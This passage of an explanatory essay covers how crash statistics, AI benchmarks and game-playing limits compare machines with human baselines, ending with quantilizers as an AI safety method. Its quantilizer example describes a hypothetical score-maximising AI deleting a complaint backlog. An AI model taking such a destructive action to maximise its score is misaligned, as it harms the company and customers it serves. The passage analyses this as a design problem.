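Robotaxis also have an advantage in injury comparisons because they often drive empty, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver inside. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang studied driverless crashes from several companies that met an objective severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 14 per cent of the crashes with an empty automated car and 44 per cent of those with an occupied one. The figure for human-driven cars was 66 per cent. Empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap between automated and human-driven cars.

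Whether to correct for empty trips depends on the purpose of the comparison. A city official counting injuries can treat an empty car as a real benefit, unless the empty trips add traffic. A passenger deciding whether to get in should ignore that benefit, since the car won't be empty. Airbags in a Waymo deploy whether or not anyone is inside, so the airbag figures give the passenger a better comparison.

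### Waymo's results as the miles accumulated

Waymo's researchers published their first comparison after 7.1 million driverless miles, and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, extended it to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed journal and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 87 to 99 per cent. (A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, given the part chance plays.)

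The company's later updates use the same general method. Waymo reported the results for 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) those for 220 million.

| Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury or fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million (to June 2026) | 82% | 82% | 95% |

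The steady 82 per cent could hide a recent decline, because each total includes all the earlier miles. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled, relative to the benchmark, in the last 51 million miles, the overall figure would have fallen only to about 79 per cent. Pooling also mixes many versions of the software. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions, but pooling them means that a new version is at first judged by the record of older ones.

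The 95 per cent reduction is based on only about three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or death, where the benchmark predicts 58. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the interval around that figure is roughly 85 to 99 per cent. The same calculation for all injury crashes, with 183 events, gives 79 to 85 per cent. These intervals account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the benchmark, which the San Francisco figures suggest can be much larger.

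The work of Teoh and colleagues, at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is especially valuable because they built their own human benchmark and judged the crashes themselves, although they had to use Waymo's mileage. Their 68 per cent reduction has an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. For some types of crash, they had too little data to conclude much. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, and the interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69 times. Over its much longer record, Waymo reports 86 per cent fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

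### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla has made larger safety claims for its supervised system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), than Waymo has for its own system. According to a letter US senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal sent to NHTSA on 16 June 2026, Tesla's chief financial officer called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person. Elon Musk, the chief executive, showed a chart with the words "85% less crashes".

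The letter followed a Reuters investigation published on 28 May. Reuters spoke to 11 traffic safety researchers, a former Tesla engineer and nine former data labellers, who had marked up video to train the software. Seven of the nine labellers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Trainers Say They Would Not Trust It To Drive Them*. Their opinions are a reason to look harder at the software, but the labellers saw only selected clips, so they can't supply a crash rate. The criticism of Tesla's arithmetic matters more. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that Reuters found Tesla's statistics were inflated by a factor of three. If that applied to the 85 per cent claim, the true reduction would be about 55 per cent.

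Senator Markey's office (2026) published the letter, which lists four problems:

- Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag deployed in its own cars, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. Tow-away crashes are far more common. On Scanlon and colleagues' national figures, this mismatch alone would make a perfectly average driver look 46 per cent safer than average.
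- It compared its own cars with all American cars, which are much older on average.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on at the moment of impact or within the five seconds before. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on cars to send in their own crash data. A crash that destroys the transmitter may never reach the total, and such crashes are likely to be among the worst.

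The first three make FSD look better than a fair comparison would, and the fourth probably does too. Tesla's strongest case is for the five-second window. A car at 60 mph covers half a mile in 30 seconds, so under a 30-second window, some crashes caused entirely by the driver count against FSD. But a five-second window misses a crash in which FSD steers into danger, the driver takes over, and the car hits something six seconds later. On the missing data, Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage or damage to a car's communications can prevent it from recording some events.

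Even if Tesla fixed all four problems, a more basic one would remain. The company tells owners to supervise FSD at all times, so its crash rate measures a person and a machine driving together. If owners prevent nine out of ten crashes that the software would have caused, the published rate includes only the tenth. Waymo's figures come from cars with nobody at the wheel, so they are much better evidence of how safely the machine drives on its own.

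Outsiders can't easily calculate crash rates themselves, because NHTSA doesn't make companies report how many miles their cars drive. The senators also say Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds the details of its crashes as confidential. The senators asked the agency to make companies report mileage, road type and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA has described its reporting rule as an early warning of defects, and the rule was never meant to support comparisons between companies.

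Jang's study compares driverless cars with human drivers without using mileage. Human drivers in rear-end crashes are as likely to hit the car ahead as to be hit from behind. For every 100 times another vehicle ran into the back of a driverless car, a driverless car ran into the back of another vehicle about 12 times (with an interval of 5 to 23). Without Waymo, the figure is 14, with a wider interval of 0 to 45. The ratio can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than people, and a car that was constantly hit from behind because it stopped for no reason would score very well on it.

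### Deaths and the rule of three

People care most about deaths, but deaths are too rare for any of these methods to work well. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American death rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

If a car has driven n miles without a fatal crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its death rate. If the true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. So one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

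Showing that a car has a lower death rate than a human baseline of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles takes about 273 million miles without a death, the distance n at which 3/n falls to 1.1 per 100 million. (The commonly quoted figure of 275 million uses a rate of 1.09.) A single death raises the requirement to about 430 million miles.

A good car can easily fail this test. One that was twice as safe as people would still cause 1.5 deaths on average in 273 million miles, and would have only a 22 per cent chance of causing none. Scanlon and colleagues calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to have an 80 per cent chance of showing a real difference from people:

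| Machine's true rate, compared with people | Miles needed for serious injuries | Miles needed for fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 million | 340 million |
| 25% | 93 million | 560 million |
| 50% | 240 million | 1,451 million |

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million driverless miles. By the rule of three, the true rate could have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles. The human rate in the same places was 2.2 per 100 million, so average drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of covering the same distance without a fatal crash.

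That human rate is twice the usual 1.1 partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes instead of people killed. If two cars collide and one person dies, that counts as one death but two vehicles. Applying the 273-million-mile figure to a fleet that counts every fatal crash its cars are in therefore mixes units. Scanlon and colleagues put the national rate on ordinary streets at 1.8 vehicles per 100 million miles. At that rate, 167 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

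Waymo has now driven further than that, but it doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes and says it has driven too few miles to test one. Its count of roughly three serious crashes includes any fatal ones, so it has had at most about three fatal crashes, not counting any without a police report. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about five over the same distance. There is more than a one-in-four chance that a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer.

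### One crash rate against four kinds of driver

All of these benchmarks average over all drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says that comparing its cars with unimpaired drivers would be useful, but that nobody knows how many miles those people drive in each city. A rough calculation can still show how much the choice of baseline matters.

The table starts from Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. The other human rates are illustrative. The sober driver's rate is based on invented figures, with drunk drivers covering 2 per cent of the miles and having 20 per cent of the injury crashes. The last two rows use Goodall's ratios from SHRP 2, where a sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver had a third fewer crashes than average and a driver with a child in the back had two thirds fewer. Most of those crashes were minor, so the ratios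 may differ for injury crashes. The final column shows a hypothetical machine with 2.6 injury crashes per million miles.

| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo at 0.67 | Invented machine at 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 3.77 | 82% fewer | 31% fewer |
| Sober driver | 3.08 | 78% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious driver | 2.52 | 73% fewer | 3% more |
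| Driver with a child in the back | 1.25 | 46% fewer | 108% more |

Waymo does better than every human baseline in the table, so on these figures the choice of baseline changes only the size of its advantage. The invented machine is safer than some baselines and more dangerous than others. Its maker could truthfully advertise 31 per cent fewer injury crashes than the average driver, even though a careful parent who switched to it would double their risk.

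The figures least favourable to Waymo are for police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, where Teoh and colleagues put its rate at 1.56 per million miles and the average human rate at 2.40. A driver with a third fewer crashes than average would have a rate of 1.60, almost the same as Waymo's, although missing Californian crash reports probably make the human figures too low.

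## Which people AI benchmarks compare machines with

Crash comparisons mostly use the average driver, because official records don't separate careful drivers from the rest. AI benchmark designers recruit their own human test-takers, so they can choose members of the public or specialists and compare a machine with the best of them, the median or anyone in between. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence for AI, changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, its set of 135 puzzle games, from the second-best player to the median one.

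### Scoring a puzzle game

The games come without instructions. A player, human or AI, sees a grid of coloured cells, presses a key or selects a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal from what changes. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

The foundation wants to know how efficiently a player learns, so it counts actions and ignores thinking time. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the score for each level that an AI completes:

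score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. If the ratio of human to AI actions were not squared, the AI that took 20 would score 50 per cent, which the foundation thought too generous.

An unfinished level scores zero, and an AI that beats the human baseline can score at most 115 per cent for a level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the total and the last a third, so an AI that stops after four levels can score at most 67 per cent. The final score is the average over all games.

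### From the second-best player to the median

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study of 458 people that produced the benchmark's human figures. Members of the public attended 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco and received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. Nobody told them that the games were a test for AI, and they had only one try at each game. About ten people usually played each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

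At first, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest number of actions. The foundation changed this mainly because of luck. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know which option was better, and the wrong one ruled out the shortest solution. Someone who guessed right could set a baseline that equally capable players who guessed wrong could not match. The median is less sensitive to one or two lucky runs.

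The foundation also raised the maximum score for a level from 100 to 115 per cent. Under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored less than 100 per cent overall.

Together the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI systems. The AI scores rose so little partly because the systems of the time finished few levels, and an unfinished level scores zero whatever the baseline is. The best system at launch scored 0.5 per cent.

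The new rule also often picks the same person as the old one. When an even number of people finish a level, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two as the baseline. The median player is therefore the second-best player when only two or three people finish. This happened on the last level, which counts most, in five of the 25 games whose human results the foundation has published.

### The players who never finished

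The foundation takes its median only from the people who completed the level. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it, in 10, 12, 20 and 40 actions. An AI then finishes it in 20.

| Human baseline | Actions | The AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 10 | 25% |
| Second-best player (the old rule) | 12 | 36% |
| Ordinary median of the four finishers | 16 | 64% |
| Upper median of the four finishers (the new rule) | 20 | 100% |
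| Median of all ten players | never finished | no score possible |

The AI matches the upper median of the people who finished, and it also finished a task that six of the ten people did not. Because most of the ten did not finish, there is no median number of actions for the whole group to put into the formula.

The published results show that this is common. They cover 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and players solved the whole game in 145 of them (42 per cent). In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The foundation chose these games to be easier than the private ones it uses for official scores, so people probably finish the private games less often.

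In sp80, a six-level game, two of twelve people finished and the median player completed two levels. A player who completes only two levels can score at most 14 per cent for the game, because those levels are worth 3 of the 21 points. ARC Prize accurately describes the new baseline in its documentation as "typical proficient human performance", but its announcement uses the phrase "more typical human play", which is easier to misread as a claim about everyone tested.

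When the foundation says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each game, not that anyone solved them all. If only one person in ten can finish a game, there is still about a one-in-four chance that at least two out of ten players will finish it. The foundation tried out 414 candidate games, so a few very hard ones may have passed by chance.

Counting everyone who stopped as a failure would instead understate human ability. Players had 20 minutes before staff asked them to finish, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes. They earned $5 for each game they solved in a session of fixed length, so they could earn more by leaving a hard game for an easier one. The foundation excluded the sessions of people who raced through games this way, but others may have given up early less obviously.

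*H-ARC* (2024), an earlier study of the first ARC test, reported both a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of human performance because it had incomplete data from 90 of 783 participants on one set of puzzles and from 242 of 946 on another. ARC Prize could similarly publish the share of people who finished each level next to the median, to show readers how selective the baseline is.

### GPT-6 Astra passes the human baseline

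In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on almost every level of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on 55 games under two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and determines what information the model retains between moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes, and 99.9 per cent in the other, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

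With the second harness, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 52 per cent fewer on average. The baseline is again the median finisher, although the foundation's summary compares Astra with "the median tested human". The median person tested was weaker than the median finisher, so the result is more impressive than the summary implies. Using the old baseline might not have changed the result much. In the example above, an AI that needed half as many actions as the upper-median finisher would have equalled the best of the ten players.

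The choice of harness changed the score by 37 points, far more than the switch from the second-best player to the median did. The foundation prefers the standard harness for comparing different companies' models, because all the models then play under the same conditions. The second harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person remembers their own reasoning from one move to the next without writing it down.

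Astra also played in a third harness that let it write and run its own programs. The foundation treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

People did better on cost, however. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. The foundation does not regard Astra as generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and much of the real world does not.

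### Educated adults, everyone alive or the best expert

ARC Prize did not try to make its San Francisco players representative of any population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, such as an American high-school diploma. The paper divides human thinking into ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, and would give the AI systems and the adults the same tasks for each.

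They want a wide sample to see the full range of human ability, but they restrict it to educated adults because many real situations call for knowledge that people gain by growing up and going to school. This restriction makes sense for testing whether a machine can cope with ordinary adult work, but it also means that the baseline describes a better-educated group than adults in general.

Burnell and colleagues would report what percentage of the sample a system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. They expect a system that is above the median on all ten to do well in many real-world settings. The median person would not pass that test. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is larger, but it must still be well under half.

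They count a system as able to match almost anyone if it reaches the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They considered requiring it to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. The 99th percentile has a milder form of the same problem, since in a sample of 100 it depends on one or two people.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing machines with the whole world population. It points out that AI researchers often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers. "Human-level" may therefore refer to quite different groups of people on different benchmarks.

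Their remedy is to rate each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it, on a logarithmic scale. In the simplest version, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. The scale would make different tests comparable. It would also show how far above or below most people a system is, which a single average can't show.

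Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so the researchers use language models to estimate how such a sample would score. They give a model one group's success rate on a question, describe that group and a larger one, and ask for the larger group's success rate.

As a check, models used the results of one subgroup, such as the younger participants, to predict the results of everyone who took a test. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Using the subgroup's unadjusted success rate as the prediction gave an error of about 7 points.

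On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the adjusted predictions were wrong by 12 to 16 points. They correlated less closely with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup rates did (about 0.83).

Extrapolating from schoolchildren or online volunteers to the whole world is a much larger step than extrapolating from part of a sample to the rest of it. Romero and colleagues also warn that language models have Western biases and that the errors grow with cultural distance. The world population is the least arbitrary baseline, but nobody can yet measure it well enough to settle a close comparison.

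Neither of these samples would be much use for a task that few people can do. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline.

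The argument for using the best attempt is that a researcher can do badly for reasons largely unrelated to ability, such as an unlucky first idea. Beating such an attempt does not show that a machine could replace a good researcher. Forecasters trying to predict when AI will speed up AI research would pick too early a date if they used a weak baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing time a model and the expert baseline need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37).

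The "best" expert tends to be better when more people try. Among equally qualified people, the best of two is on average at the 67th percentile, the best of three at the 75th and the best of ten at the 91st. TasteVal had about three experts per task, so its baseline is a good specialist rather than the best in the field. Ten per task would probably have set a higher standard and reduced Opus 5.5's lead.

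However, the comparison favours the humans in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the model's six runs on each task but used only the best human run. An average run by Opus 5.5 also cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary. An AI system can therefore look expensive compared with a member of the public playing a puzzle game but very cheap compared with a specialist.

"Human-level" means something different under each of these choices:

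| Human baseline | A "human-level" system | People it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, second-best player | is as efficient as a strong and possibly lucky player | most of those tested |
| ARC-AGI-3, median finisher | is as efficient as a typical person who solved the level | everyone who got stuck or gave up |
| Burnell and colleagues, median on all ten faculties | does better than half of educated adults at every kind of thinking | children and adults with less schooling |
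| Romero and colleagues, world population | can answer questions that a stated share of humanity can answer | nobody, in principle |
| TasteVal, best expert attempt | designs experiments as well as the best of a few specialists | nearly everyone |

A system could be at human level in the third row and far below human level in the last row, or the reverse. For example, a model that designs excellent experiments but is worse than most adults at social cognition would pass only the last test.

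### How test conditions move the baseline

Two research teams could test the same people under different conditions and get different baselines. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *HumanVQA*, using benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. They gave 960 questions from ten benchmarks to 153 people, who each answered questions under four conditions. The picture stayed on the screen either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and the question came either before the picture or only after it.

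People were right 67 per cent of the time when they had a brief glimpse before reading the question, and 81 per cent of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they wanted. On one benchmark the difference was 24 points. Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 did better than people in the first condition, but only 6 did better than people in the second.

Human accuracy also depended on the number of answer options. Most of the study used two per question. When Kang and colleagues restored the longer lists that four of the benchmarks had originally offered, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points.

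They also could not reproduce some published human scores. V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, reports human accuracy of 99 per cent, but their participants scored at most 61 per cent, on questions where guessing gives 50. The original participants may have been able to zoom in, whereas everyone in the new study saw pictures of a fixed size. Neither figure is wrong, but a model scoring 80 per cent would be well below the published human score and well above the new one.

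Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and setting no time limit, because this is closest to how models take the test. However, it is often impossible to test people and AI systems under identical conditions. In ARC-AGI-3, people had unlimited actions but only 30 minutes. The foundation sets no time limit for AI systems but stops them once they have used five times the human baseline of actions on a level. This cutoff probably has very little effect on scores, since an AI that needed that many actions would get at most 4 per cent for the level.

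Jaffe and Sherburn went further than most to help their human participants do well. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting, and gave people and models the same computing budget and the same AI assistant to write the code.

Benchmarks also compare machines with the people who set the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, moral judgement and social situations. On average, they agreed with the official answers only 69.7 per cent of the time. On whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

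A model that scored 80 per cent on these benchmarks would count as better than human, but it might only be better at agreeing with whoever wrote the answer key. Ying and colleagues therefore distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which give a similar spread of answers and make similar mistakes. Human-likeness is the more meaningful comparison for a question that may have no correct answer, such as whether a joke is dark, but there is little reason to want a machine to copy human mistakes in mathematics.

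### Human test-takers who use AI

Researchers who recruit people online also have to worry about whether a human answered the questions. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They recorded keystrokes and pasted text, and used these and the answers themselves to judge whether a participant had used a language model for any written reply. They flagged 8 per cent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform for research studies, and 83.7 per cent on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Nees had recruited drivers for the 2019 survey about self-driving cars.

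Asking people not to use AI may help a little. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 people they had asked and four of the 50 they had not, a difference that could easily be chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which up to 24 per cent of online workers used language models even though the researchers had asked them not to.

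Both studies involved writing, and people may be less tempted to use AI for a puzzle or a question about a picture. But benchmark designers often pay a bonus for correct answers, which gives participants a reason to cheat that they wouldn't have in an opinion survey. AI systems have also become much better at operating a web browser since 2025.

Participants who secretly use AI distort some human baselines more than others. Suppose unaided people score 60 per cent on a test and an AI model scores 95. If 8 per cent of the participants secretly use the model, the mean rises to about 63 per cent and the median hardly moves. If 84 per cent use it, the mean is about 89 per cent and the median participant is reporting the AI's answers. If the designers use the best attempt as their baseline, one cheat is enough to replace the human score with the AI's, and if they use the second-best attempt, it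 takes two.

ARC Prize largely avoids the problem by testing people in person. Jaffe and Sherburn, whose best-attempt baseline is the most exposed to it, did not let their experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

Barring experts from using AI keeps the human baseline separate from AI performance, but it also makes the baseline less like real work, since many researchers now use AI. The baseline then measures what an expert can do alone. To find out whether an AI system adds anything to a laboratory, one would compare it with an expert who has the usual AI tools. Thatcham Research proposed a similar standard for cars, a competent driver with the best available driver assistance.

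### Standards for reporting human baselines

Readers can judge a human baseline only if its designers say how they obtained it. Kang and colleagues checked the papers that introduced 101 benchmarks of questions about pictures. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people had taken the test. Only one mentioned a time limit. Nobody can repeat the human tests without such details, though leaving them out doesn't show that the tests were careless.

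Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found similar faults in human baselines across AI research. Samples were small or recruited for convenience, people and models sometimes took different versions of a test, and researchers often gave no measure of uncertainty.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They refer readers to Wei and colleagues for fuller guidance on human baselines, and ask AI companies to publish at least the following:

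- how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the researchers recruited them
- their scores, with a measure of uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the AI test
- how much time they had, which tools they could use and what motivated them to do well

The last item is included because people, like models, can perform below their ability. If bored or badly paid experts set a low baseline, a model will look more dangerous than it is. A baseline set too high is the more serious error for safety, since developers may take a score below expert level as evidence that a model poses little risk.

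STREAM illustrates its standard with a hypothetical study of 15 experts with doctorates. The experts have eight hours and full internet access, except for AI assistants, and earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores. Their mean score is 62 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 52 to 72. Without the interval, a reader might conclude that a model scoring 57 per cent was worse than experts, but a sample of 15 is too small to tell.

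A company that has no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues accept comparisons with other AI models in some cases, but warn that if each new model only has to look similar to the last one, models can reach a dangerous level of ability in small steps. Repeated speed studies can push up a speed limit in much the same way.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three leading AI models from spring 2025. Google DeepMind's report on one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared it only with earlier Gemini models and showed a modest improvement on each of six tests. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and roughly level with them on the other three.

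On one of the six, a test of practical virology, the experts had to pick out every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. OpenAI's o3 scored 59 per cent when it had to pick one answer and 44 per cent when it had to pick out every correct one, so Gemini's result against the experts on that test is probably too favourable.

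## Whether staying within the human range makes an AI system safe

Besides using human results on benchmarks to judge what an AI system can do, developers can restrict its actions to the range seen in people. DeepMind tried this with AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which two players build bases and command armies in real time.

### AlphaStar's clicks

Earlier StarCraft programs could issue tens of thousands of actions a minute, far more than any person can. To make the contest fairer, DeepMind based AlphaStar's limits on statistics from human play. The program could average at most 600 actions per minute over 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over a minute. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each.

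DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the results, reported that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Many viewers disagreed, because it controlled its units in battle with a speed and precision they had never seen from a person. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note explaining that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

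Comparing the fastest bursts of play was almost as misleading as comparing average speeds. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that in the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower both on average (180 actions per minute against 270) and in its fastest five seconds (495 against 615). But MaNa reached 615 early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, perhaps to warm up, while AlphaStar reached 495 in the battle that probably won it the game, mostly with precise commands to its army.

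Korzekwa also examined 15 games between professionals. In their fastest five seconds of combat, the players usually made 200 to 350 actions per minute, and Korzekwa found no clear case above 450 without filler. One player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar exceeded 400 in combat 14 times in its five games against MaNa. The 600 limit is close to what professionals reach outside combat, where speed matters least, so AlphaStar could obey it and still fight faster than any of them.

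Critics also counted AlphaStar's actions differently. *Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarises an analysis by Aleksi Pietikäinen, who put the program's rate at over 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time. The game's own counter gives some actions extra weight, which probably explains much of the difference.

DeepMind (2019) says it set stronger limits for its next version, with TLO's help. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* gives the new cap as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute. That is less than half the old five-second limit, although the two versions may count actions differently. The table shows the rates the game recorded for each of the three playable races when this version played people online.

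| Race | AlphaStar, average | People, average | AlphaStar, 99.9th percentile | People, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

People were faster on every measure, but these figures combine combat with everything else, so Korzekwa's objection may still apply. The program could also use all 22 actions in a single second. However, TLO, who co-wrote the paper, thought its control was excellent but not superhuman.

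Under the new limits, AlphaStar was still rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. In a simplified test, Vinyals and colleagues found that both lowering and raising the cap made AlphaStar weaker. With a higher cap, the program may have spent its training on fast unit control instead of learning varied strategies.

### Drawing from the best of what people do

A speed cap deals with one kind of unfair advantage in one game. A general-purpose AI system could cause harm in too many ways for anyone to list a human limit for each. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more general method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Taylor's "quantilizer" chooses from the best of the actions people might take, instead of looking for the best possible action.

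To build a quantiliser, a designer needs a score for each action and an estimate of how often people would take it. The system ranks the actions by expected score. It collects actions from the top of the ranking until together they account for a fraction q of people's choices. It then picks at random from that group, in proportion to how often people choose each one. With q = 1, it imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser, which always takes the highest-scoring action that people ever take.

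Suppose a company wants an AI system to clear a backlog of customer complaints and scores it on how quickly the backlog shrinks. The figures in this example are invented.

| Action | Score | People | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer complaints in order | 50 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer the easy ones first | 60 | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write a template for common complaints | 80 | 9% | 90% | 0 | 0 |
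| Refund everyone | 90 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% | 0 |
| Delete the backlog | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |

The maximiser stays within the human range, since one employee in a thousand would delete the backlog, but it does the worst thing in that range every time. A quantilizer is safer because it also stays fairly close to how often people take each action. With q = 0.1, it deletes the backlog at most ten times as often as people do.

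The same limit applies to any harm. Here p(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and c(a) is the amount of harm it causes, which is never negative.

1. The quantilizer either drops an action or multiplies its human probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q.
2. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a)c(a).

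The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of human actions. If people cause some disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most once in 10,000. The designers don't have to foresee the disaster or include it in the score, because the proof covers every possible harm. MIRI adds that no other method achieves a higher expected score under the same guarantee.

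*Explained simply*, an online discussion of the idea, suggests a practical way to approximate it with a language model trained only to predict human text. The developer draws 100 answers from the model and uses the highest-scoring one. If the model gives a disastrous answer once in a million draws, the chance that the 100 draws include one is at most 1 in 10,000, so the system can't choose a disastrous answer more often than that.

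The guarantee covers harms but not lost benefits. *When to use quantilization* points out that a quantilizer may stop doing things whose value the score leaves out. In the example, an employee who reads complaints in order might occasionally notice that a product is dangerous. Neither quantilizer reads them in order, so that benefit would disappear, and no bound on harms would reveal the loss. If hidden gains and hidden losses can both be unlimited, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

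### Harms too rare to measure

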